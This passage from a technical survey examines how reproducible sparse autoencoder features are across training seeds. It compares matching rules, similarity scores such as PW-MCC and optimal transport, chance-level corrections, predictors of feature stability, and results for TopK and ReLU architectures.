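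Nearest-neighbour matching in the other direction also gives two shared features and a mean of 0.73, because B2's best partner is A2. As a check, Peng and colleagues use an even stricter rule, "exclusive" matching, which counts a pair only if neither feature has another partner above the threshold. B1 has two partners above the threshold, so the rule drops both pairs containing B1 and leaves A3 and B3 as the only match.

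Whether A2 should count as shared depends on the purpose. Its cosine with B1 is 0.75, so intervening on B1 would partly reproduce the effect of intervening on A2. But the cosines also imply that A1 and A2 have a cosine of at least 0.5 with each other. A may have split what B represents with one feature into two, in which case the separate labels of A1 and A2 could not both apply to B1.

Hungarian matching can separate two nearly identical features because it maximises the total similarity across all pairs, not the similarity of each pair. Suppose A1 has cosines of 0.95 and 0.65 with B1 and B2, and A2 has cosines of 0.72 and 0.10. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.05, but pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.37. The algorithm therefore chooses the second option, which leaves A1 with a partner below the threshold.

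### How much the matching rule matters in practice

For SAEs that differ only in their seed, the choice of rule has made little difference. Paulo and Belrose found the shared fraction "essentially unchanged" when they replaced Hungarian matching with nearest neighbours. The great majority of features had the same similarity under both rules. The exceptions were features whose nearest neighbour already had another partner, like A2 in the example. Average similarity also followed much the same trend under both rules when the researchers varied dictionary size, sparsity and training time.

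*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov and colleagues, also reports close agreement between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching. They used nearest neighbours because the method takes much less computation and gives a separate result for each feature, then repeated the matching with the Hungarian algorithm as a check. The number of features matched by both methods, divided by the number matched by at least one, was 0.978.

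Avoiding the Hungarian algorithm saves considerable time for large SAEs, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. A single comparison of two SAEs with 65,536 features took Song and colleagues a few hours. Some seed comparisons still use nearest-neighbour matching, including those in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

These checks cover pairs of equal size with the same settings, and the rules' results should differ more when the sizes differ. If A has twice as many features as B, a one-to-one matching leaves half of A's features unmatched, however similar the dictionaries are. A near-duplicate within one dictionary has a similar effect. Both kinds of result are easy to report. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives the mean maximum cosine, the fraction of features whose maximum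 exceeds 0.7, and the fraction that pass the stricter test of Paulo and Belrose.

### The PW-MCC score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their *Position* paper, propose a standard score for agreement between runs. They call it the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $m$ features,

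$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m}\, \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

The MCC score is the Hungarian average from above, except that it ignores the sign of the cosine. Despite its name, it doesn't measure the correlation of activations. With more than two runs, the score is averaged over all pairs of runs. Choi and colleagues use MCC to mean the average correlation of activations after matching, so figures from the two papers aren't comparable.

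Ignoring the sign of the cosine similarity is questionable for SAEs. Because activations are never negative, features with directions $d$ and $-d$ push the reconstruction in opposite ways, yet PW-MCC would score them as a perfect match. Peng and colleagues keep the sign when they compare SAEs and drop it only for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary.

A single average also isn't enough to calculate the fraction of features that are shared. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, in which case all features are shared at a threshold of 0.7. It could also mean that three quarters of the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.2, in which case only three quarters of the features are shared. Nor does the average show differences between common and rare features. In one pair of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the 33 most frequently active features had an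 average cosine of 0.96, and the 127 rarest had an average of 0.51. For this reason, Song and colleagues also report their scores by activation frequency.

SAEs can recover the true features and still get a low PW-MCC. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data with 80 true ones. The best match for each true feature had an average similarity of 0.95, but PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. An SAE with more features than the data can learn several acceptable versions of one true feature, and different runs learn different versions. The gap is also wider because PW-MCC averages over all 160 features, while the comparison with the true features uses only the best 80.

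To check whether decoder similarity reflects similarity in meaning, Song and colleagues had a language model describe both features in each matched pair and rate how similar the descriptions were. Each rating in the table is an average over 20 sampled pairs.

| Cosine of the pair | Similarity of descriptions (out of 10) | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.3 | 83% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.1 | 9% |
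| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.3 | 6% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.2 | 2% |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.2% |

This supports using decoder cosine to judge whether a label will carry over. But the top group holds 83% of the pairs and spans similarities from 0.58 to 1, so the test gives little indication of where in that range the meanings begin to differ. In one pair that Paulo and Belrose describe, with a similarity of 0.75, both features responded to percent signs. In another, with a similarity of 0.44, one feature responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. They chose these pairs to illustrate the contrast, so the pairs may not be typical.

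### Semantic optimal transport

Two features correlate only if they are active on the same tokens, so correlation does not capture the similarity between features that respond to different examples of the same concept. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) addresses this by treating a feature as a distribution over contexts.

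For each feature, they collect the token positions where it is most active. Each position $t$ gets a weight proportional to the activation there, scaled so that the weights add up to one. They represent each position by the network's activation vector $z_t$ at a common reference layer. The distance between two features is the cheapest way to turn one set of weights into the other:

$$D(i, j) = \min_{T} \sum_{p, q} T_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q)$$

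Here $p$ runs over the top positions of feature $i$ and $q$ over those of feature $j$. $T_{pq}$ is the weight moved from $p$ to $q$, and $c$ is the penalty for moving it, which is small for similar contexts. The moved weights must add up to the original weights at $p$ and $q$. The result is a Wasserstein distance.

Suppose one feature has weight 0.6 on "Paris" and 0.4 on "London", and another has 0.5 each on "Paris" and "Rome". If any two capitals are 0.2 apart, the most efficient plan leaves 0.5 on "Paris" and moves the other 0.5 to "Rome", so the distance between the features is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A feature that responds only to semicolons would be much further away. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant doesn't change the distance, because the weights are scaled to add up to one. The method ignores weak activations and doesn't measure what the features add to the reconstruction.

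Cao and colleagues tested the method by matching features between layers of one model. They sampled 100 matched pairs for each setting, had a language model describe each feature from the tokens that activate it, and asked it whether the two descriptions in each pair were similar. The table shows the percentage of pairs it judged similar.

| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | Decoder Euclidean distance |
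|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The advantage is large on Gemma-2-2B and small on GPT-2, where the margins of error for neighbouring layers overlap. The test also somewhat favours the new method, because the descriptions come from activating tokens, which the method compares. In a second test, Cao and colleagues replaced features with their matched partners and measured the effect on the reconstruction and the network's predictions. The methods nearly tied, with Euclidean distance doing slightly better than optimal transport on both measures for layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2.

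Another test used only one layer of Gemma-2-2B, so all the decoder directions were in the same space. It used features that respond to sums of two digits, such as one that is active only when the first digit is 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced which match ranked the optimal-transport matches well above the others. This test is closer to a comparison between seeds, although Cao and colleagues didn't compare separately trained SAEs of the same layer. Two such SAEs would already share a reference layer, so the method should be easy to apply.

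The same distance can simplify a circuit by grouping features with similar meanings into "supernodes". To test the groups, Cao and colleagues had a language model describe each supernode from half of its features, then pick out one of the remaining members from among features of other supernodes. Over 200 circuits of 50 features on Gemma-2-2B, the model picked correctly 60% of the time with optimal transport and 52% with decoder cosine. On GPT-2, both methods scored 69%. For circuits of 200 features, optimal transport scored 64% and decoder cosine 55% on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 74% and 72% on GPT-2.

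Grouping features could make circuits easier to reproduce in another SAE. If two SAEs divide a concept into different features, a circuit of individual features won't match, but the groups of features (supernodes) might still correspond. Testing this would require building the same circuit in SAEs trained with different seeds and comparing the supernodes.

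## Deciding which features count as shared

Similarity between features is a matter of degree, so researchers use a rule to label each feature as shared or not before calculating the fraction that two SAEs share. The rules in use can give very different fractions for the same pair of SAEs, so a shared fraction means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

### The strict rule and the loose rule

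The strictest rule in common use comes from Paulo and Belrose, who count a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. They called all other features "orphans" in the first version of their paper and "unpaired" in the published version.

Without the cosine conditions, agreement between the two matchings would be weak evidence that a feature is shared. Hungarian matching gives every feature a partner, however poor the match, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that both matchings can pair a feature with the same partner at only moderate similarity. If an SAE uses one vector as both encoder and decoder direction, the two matchings are identical, so they would agree on every feature even if the dictionaries had nothing in common.

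Under the loose rule, which compares only decoder directions, a feature counts as shared if it has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any feature in the other SAE. Several features may match the same one. A feature whose encoder direction has shifted because its neighbours changed can pass this rule but fail the strict one.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, by Jedryszek and Crook, applies both rules to the same SAEs. The table shows the results for SAEs with 1,568 features trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with and without a penalty on the size of the weights. A feature counts as "live" if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1, which excludes features that collapsed during training.

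| Weight penalty | Loose rule | Strict rule, all features | Strict rule, live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| L1 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| L2 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

The L2 penalty makes features less reproducible under the loose rule but far more reproducible under the strict one. The ratio between the two counts also varies. On MNIST without a penalty, the loose count is 28 times the strict count. For SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with the L2 penalty, the loose figure is about 50% and the strict figure about 35%, a ratio of roughly 1.4.

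The shared fraction also depends on how many features are live. On Pythia-70M, the L2 penalty raised the strictly shared fraction of live features from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAEs that Jedryszek and Crook used for steering, it also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. If the percentages hold for those SAEs, the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600.

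Peng and colleagues call a feature "persistent" if it has a match in every larger SAE. In one of their SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% of features were persistent, while 87% had a match in an SAE of the same size with a different seed. Almost the same proportion were persistent in that second SAE, but this doesn't show that the same features persisted in both.

### Moving the threshold

Paulo and Belrose found that the similarities of matched features form two clusters, one high and one low. A threshold between the clusters can separate shared features from the rest, and its exact position matters little if few features lie in the gap. Suppose half of a dictionary's features have similarities above 0.9, 40% have similarities below 0.4, and the other 10% are spread evenly between. Then 56% of features count as shared at a threshold of 0.6, and 52% at 0.8. If all the features were spread evenly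 between 0.4 and 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 would cut the shared fraction from 60% to 20%.

Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, varied the threshold for several kinds of SAE on GPT-2. Raising it always left fewer features that recurred in nearly every run and more that recurred in almost none. At every threshold, ReLU SAEs were the most stable, followed by JumpReLU SAEs and then TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which were nearly identical. A comparison between architectures may therefore hold across thresholds even though the percentages change.

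A threshold of 0.7 also allows a feature's counterparts in two other runs to be unrelated to each other. If two directions each have a cosine of $t$ with a third, their cosine with each other can be as low as $2t^2 - 1$. At $t = 0.7$ that is −0.02, which corresponds to an angle slightly over 90°. The threshold would have to be about 0.92 to guarantee that the two counterparts also match each other at 0.7. When a label is carried through a series of retrained SAEs, each new SAE should therefore be compared with the original, not just with the one before it.

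### Reappearance probability

A comparison of two runs gives each feature a single yes or no, which depends partly on luck. Gerasimov and colleagues instead estimate how often a feature would recur if training were repeated many times. They train $N + 1$ SAEs that differ only in their starting weights and choose one as the anchor. For feature $i$ of the anchor, the reappearance probability is

$$p_i = \Pr\Big(\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big)$$

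where $d_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$ in another run $k$. This is the loose rule, applied to a randomly chosen run. If the feature has a counterpart in $X_i$ of the $N$ other runs, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}$$

Because the runs are independent, $X_i$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment they trained 96 SAEs, which gives 95 comparisons. A feature is therefore stable if it reappears in at least 91 runs, since 90 would give an estimate of only 0.947, and unstable if it reappears in four or fewer. Features between the two cut-offs get neither label.

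Most studies have far fewer runs. With only two comparisons, a natural rule is to call a feature stable if it reappears in both. Under this rule, a feature with a 0.75 probability of reappearing in each comparison is called stable only 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time. The table gives the probability that a feature is called stable under three designs.

| True reappearance probability | In both of 2 runs | In all of 4 runs | In at least 91 of 95 runs |
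|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 6% | Almost 0% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 32% | Almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 66% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 81% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96% | 99.7% |

The label "unstable" has the same problem. A feature with a 0.25 probability of reappearing in any one retraining will be missing from both comparison runs 56% of the time.

Two comparison runs describe a whole dictionary better than one. The expected shared fraction under the loose rule equals the average reappearance probability, so a fraction of 75% could mean that every feature has a probability of 0.75, or that three quarters of the features always recur and the rest never do. A single comparison can't distinguish these cases. With two, the share of features found in both runs would be about 56% in the first case and 75% in the second. In the GPT-2 experiment, the average was about 0.75, and most features had probabilities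 near 0 or 1.

If most features recur either almost always or almost never, it is worth it for someone with a finding about one feature to train a few more SAEs and find out which kind it is. The answer applies only to the conditions that the runs represent, though. A probability of 0.95 across starting weights doesn't predict whether the feature would recur with another corpus or dictionary size.

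### Chance levels

Some similarity between two dictionaries arises by chance, because each feature gets to choose the best of many candidates. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one such cosine is at most $x$, then the probability that the best of $m$ independent candidates is at most $x$ is

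$$F(x)^m$$

In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036. It exceeds 0.14 only about once in 20,000 tries, so if a feature is compared with 16,384 random directions, the closest one typically has a cosine of about 0.14. Random directions would essentially never reach 0.7.

Chance similarity matters more for small networks and for average scores. *Sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, an early LessWrong post, compared SAEs of different sizes on a layer with 128 neurons. When each of 1,024 features was matched to the most similar feature in a dictionary of 8,192, the cosine similarities had two peaks, near 0.3 and near 1. Below 0.5, their distribution was almost the same as for random dictionaries of the same sizes. An average of 0.3 could therefore look like partial agreement when there is none. The post also notes that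 a feature at chance level could be dead, fitting noise, or meaningful but missing from the larger dictionary.

Two studies from 2026 apply this correction to their scores. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) derives a formula for the expected MMCS of random dictionaries that matches simulated values to within 0.03% for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. On a 128-dimensional transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, TopK SAEs trained with different seeds eventually reached an MMCS of 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level. On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, the scores were 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

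These ratios seem to show better agreement on Pythia-410M, but the chance level is lower there. On the arithmetic model it is 0.73 / 2.44 = 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times chance. With about 8,000 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, chance is about 0.12. A ratio of 4.3 to 4.7 would then correspond to an MMCS of only 0.52 to 0.56. A fairer comparison divides the gain over chance by the largest possible gain:

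$$\frac{\text{MMCS} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

This gives 0.61 for the arithmetic model and, on the same assumption about dictionary size, 0.45 to 0.50 for Pythia-410M.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, also listed as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, computes a separate chance level for each measure because chance levels differ. Hungarian matching, for example, doesn't let features share a partner, so its average for random dictionaries is lower than the nearest-neighbour average. When SAEs were trained on stored activations with limited compute, reconstruction could seem to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement in activations and functional effects lagged behind. The study therefore recommends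 reporting reconstruction, decoder similarity relative to chance, and agreement in activations on new text, along with a check against known features or a downstream task.

Two SAEs can score above chance without having learned the same structure from the data. Their directions concentrate where the network's activations vary most, so even unrelated features can look similar. If all the directions lay in the same 100 dimensions of a 768-dimensional space, the best of 16,384 random candidates would have a cosine of nearly 0.4 instead of 0.14. The training procedure can also create agreement. Liu found that resampling, which gives dead features new starting weights during training, raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, about three times chance. MMCS then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the early score to training dynamics rather than learned structure.

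### Predicting stability from a single run

Estimating how likely a feature is to reappear takes many training runs, but someone using a downloaded SAE may have only one. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Lim, Dasari and colleagues, tests whether measurements on a single SAE can predict which of its features will reappear in other runs.

One study trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and up to a billion tokens. A feature counted as stable if both other runs had a feature whose decoder cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7, and unstable if neither did. The study excluded features with a match in only one other run, as well as features that fired fewer than 100 times on 1.3 million test tokens. A logistic regression then used six statistics to predict whether a feature was stable or unstable.

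Lim and colleagues scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 64 active features per token, the classifier scored 0.869 using all six statistics and 0.610 using only activation frequency, which earlier work had linked to stability. The table shows how well each statistic did by itself and how much the combined score fell without it.

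| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Average cosine between the feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Increase in reconstruction error when the feature is set to zero on tokens where it is active | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average activation when the feature is active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
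| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder direction | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which the feature is active | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | Constant added to the feature's raw score | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Neighbour crowding is the best single predictor, and it can be computed from the decoder weights alone. Reconstruction contribution predicts almost as well on its own but adds little when combined with the other predictors, probably because it overlaps with mean activation. When decoder directions have length one, removing a strongly active feature tends to cause a large reconstruction error.

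Features with close neighbours were more likely to recur across runs than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to include the isolated features, while a crowded region could be covered by different features in different runs. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that attract features in every run, and that isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights.

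The link between crowding and stability could have a less interesting explanation, since both depend on decoder cosines. If features are packed closely in both dictionaries, a crowded feature might have a match above 0.7 simply because it has many candidates nearby. Lim and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first test, they applied a random rotation to the other dictionary, which preserves the angles within that dictionary but removes any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, no feature had a match above 0.7, so they labelled the best-matching features stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501, so dense packing alone doesn't explain the result. However, a random rotation also moves the dictionary away from the part of the space where the activations lie, so this test can't rule out that crowded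 features match merely because both dictionaries are dense in the same places.

The activation test checks whether a stable feature's closest match in another run is just an arbitrary direction in a crowded region. Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of each stable feature with those of its closest match, and the median correlation was 0.90. For the second-closest match, it was at most 0.03. An arbitrary direction would not be expected to fire on the same tokens so consistently. Agreement was even higher for the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than for the most isolated tenth (0.87). Counting a feature as stable only if the correlation was also at least 0.5 in both other runs left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.872.

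This is also evidence for the loose rule. At least in these SAEs, features that pass it in every run usually respond to the same inputs as their counterparts, even though the rule ignores the encoder.

The classifier also works on other networks. Lim and colleagues trained it on Pythia-70M and applied it to SAEs on three larger models, after rescaling each statistic to the new model's mean and standard deviation. The rescaling doesn't require stability labels.

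| Target model | Classifier from Pythia-70M | Classifier trained on the target | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

Without the rescaling, the score on GPT-2 was 0.414, worse than guessing. The spread of reconstruction contributions is 142 times as large in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M, so this statistic dominated the prediction. Transfer between training lengths was also poor. A classifier fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored at most 0.697 on SAEs trained on a billion. Among labelled features, 15% were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at a billion.

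The main score may be somewhat too high, because it excludes features that recurred in only one run, and these are probably among the hardest to classify. The labels also come from just two comparisons. When Lim and colleagues trained five SAEs and used four comparisons, the AUROC of crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857. The increase could come from less noisy labels or from the stricter rule, which excludes more of the intermediate features.

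Prediction is harder when fewer features are stable. At 256 active features per token, only 3.4% of all features were stable, and the AUROC fell to 0.708. Dead features account for part of the low share, but even among live features, only about 16% were stable. Lim and colleagues also tried replacing the 0.7 threshold with one based on the similarity of unrelated features in the same dictionary. This raised the share of matching features to 12.6–15%, still far below the 65.7–83.5% for SAEs with 64 or 128 active features per token.

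A feature's text label can also help predict whether the feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of 100 labelled examples, then asked it to classify 50 stable and 50 unstable features from their automatically generated descriptions. It classified 88% of them correctly without seeing any weights or activations. The test used only features from the two extremes of stability, so accuracy would probably be lower on a whole dictionary.

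Both methods predict only whether a feature will recur from new starting weights, because Lim and colleagues also kept the data and their order fixed. Someone with a single SAE can use high predicted stability to choose which features to study first, but Lim and colleagues didn't test whether intervening on a feature's counterpart in another SAE has the same effect.

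## How many features recur when only the seed changes

Researchers who retrained an SAE, changing only its starting weights, have reported that anywhere from under 2% to 93% of features were shared. The fraction depends on the rule for labelling a feature as shared, the dictionary size and the training details, so a fraction from one study is a poor guide to an SAE from another.

### The 42% and 30% figures

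Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens. Under their strict rule, which requires a close match in both the encoder and the decoder, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features.

They then trained seven more SAEs and found that, on average, about 35% of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a counterpart in each run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight, so some features must be much more likely to recur than others. Since the overall rate was 42%, the roughly 65% of features with at least one counterpart must have averaged one in about two thirds of the runs.

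The share of unmatched features fell slowly as the number of runs grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would stay unmatched even with many more runs.

On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30% of their features. The model, the training text and the dictionary size all differ from the Pythia experiment, so we can't tell from these two figures alone what lowered the fraction.

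Paulo and Belrose report the same three figures in their 2025 preprint and in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. But an earlier blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where they did this work, gave 53% instead of 42% for what looks like the same experiment, with the same model, layer, dictionary size, number of tokens and labelling rule. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the gap suggests that a ten-point difference between two studies may mean little.

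### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs under the loose rule, which compares only decoder directions.

They also compared architectures on the same layer with the same dictionary size. "Stable" features reappeared in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%. HierarchicalTopK trains a single SAE to reconstruct well at several values of *k*.

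| SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
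| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

For the TopK SAE with 64 active features, 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. The other 38% must have reappeared in about 60% of runs on average, since the mean across all features was 75%.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion. As the number increased, the share of unstable features fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the share of stable ones kept rising, but more and more slowly. At least in this set-up, a small group of features seems to depend on the seed however long training lasts.

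### Why the figures differ

The labelling rule affects the reported figure even within one experiment. The GPT-2 result can be reported as 75%, the average probability that a feature reappears, or as 52%, the share of features that recur almost every time. Neither is comparable with the 42% from Pythia-160M, because that count also required the encoders to match.

**Larger dictionaries** usually share a smaller fraction of their features. Paulo and Belrose found this in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, and Peng and colleagues found it in SAEs trained on text embeddings. In the text-embedding SAEs, the fraction of features with a match in another SAE of the same size was 92% for 512 features, 87% for 4,096 and 54% for 32,768. The largest SAEs also had 64 active features per input instead of 32, which may account for part of the last drop.

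*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with only 15 features, trained on activations for whole sentences. On average, 93% of its features matched across five seeds.

The effect of size also varies with the model and layer. Gerasimov and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 features. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% in the larger dictionary. On layer 4 of GPT-2, it fell from 22% to 9%, and the share of stable features rose slightly. The loose matching rule may help larger dictionaries here, because each feature has more candidate matches.

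**The number of active features**, *k*, has a large effect on recurrence in TopK SAEs. In the GPT-2 table, raising *k* from 32 to 80 more than doubled the unstable share. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim et al.) reports that the share of Pythia-70M features that recurred in both of two other runs was 64% at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256.

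Song and colleagues tried values of *k* from 20 to 640 and found the highest agreement between seeds at 20 on Pythia-160M but at 80 on Gemma-2-2B, so a smaller *k* is not always better. In a synthetic test where each input contained eight true features, SAEs recovered them best at *k* = 8, and recovery fell faster below that value than above it. An SAE has to merge or ignore true features when *k* is too small, and can learn near-duplicates that vary between runs when *k* is too large.

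Shorter training also lowers the fraction of features shared across seeds. On Pythia-70M, that fraction rose along an S-shaped curve as training increased from 50 million to a billion tokens at *k* = 64 and 128, but it stayed near zero at *k* = 256.

**Dead features** lower the fraction of features that recur because they stay close to their initial directions and so rarely have a counterpart. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with *k* = 256, 69% of the features never fired. Dead features may also explain part of the contrast with *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, in which Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the same layer of Pythia-70M. Without a weight penalty, fewer than 10% of their features passed the loose rule and fewer than 2% passed the strict one.

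Jedryszek and Crook counted all 16,384 features of one of these SAEs as live, because each feature's encoder and decoder directions were similar. But the two directions were identical at the start of training, so a feature that never fired would also pass this test. The average best match had a cosine of at most 0.32, compared with about 0.18 for random directions. Many features may therefore have hardly moved from their starting weights.

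Stability also varies by layer, but the pattern differs between studies. On GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. For MLP outputs in Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

Lim and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues all kept the data order fixed across runs. Lim and colleagues think this makes runs easier to match, so all three studies may overstate how well one team's SAE would agree with another's.

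### The dispute over TopK and L1

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs learned similar features from different seeds, but SAEs trained only to preserve the network's output did not, apparently because many sets of features can produce the same output.

According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier work found that over 90% of features recurred between seeds on GPT-2, but it used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries. When they compared architectures on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

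The GPT-2 table above shows the same pattern. With just over 60 active features per token, 81% of the ReLU SAE's features were stable, compared with 52% for TopK. The ReLU SAE also reconstructed the activations less well, so it may have left out details that different runs capture differently. But this can't explain the whole gap. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 had nearly the same explained variance, about 86%, and a larger share of the ReLU SAE's features were still stable (76% against 62%).

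Song and colleagues found the opposite. They trained seven SAE architectures on 500 million tokens, with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and 65,536 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives results for five of the architectures using PW-MCC, their measure of average decoder similarity after one-to-one matching.

| SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
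| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.474 | 0.572 |

Dead features may explain much of this result. Song and colleagues found more of them in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M, and PW-MCC counts them like any other feature. If half of an SAE's features were dead, with an average similarity of 0.1, and the live half averaged 0.85, the SAE would score 0.475. That is about the same as the ReLU SAE in the table, even though the live features would agree better than the average TopK feature. The real proportions may differ, but a low score doesn't imply that the live features are unstable.

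The scores also depend on the settings, which Song and colleagues tuned for agreement in each architecture without matching sparsity. On Pythia-160M, the best ReLU penalty was the strongest they tried and the best *k* was the smallest they tried, so a wider search might have raised either score. JumpReLU scored 0.495 on one model and 0.741 on another, so an architecture's score may not carry over between models.

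### Reasons to expect one or the other to be stable

Song and colleagues support their result with a theorem. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct the data exactly using *k* active features per input, and in each dictionary different sets of *k* activations always give different outputs. If the data also contain enough combinations of features, the dictionaries must be the same up to the order and scale of their features. For a dictionary of $m$ features, the number of examples that the theorem uses is

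$$n = k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

With $m = 16{,}384$ and $k = 20$, this is about $10^{133}$, far more than the 500 million tokens used in training. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations exactly. For both reasons, Song and colleagues treat their scores on language models as empirical evidence of consistency, not as a consequence of the theorem.

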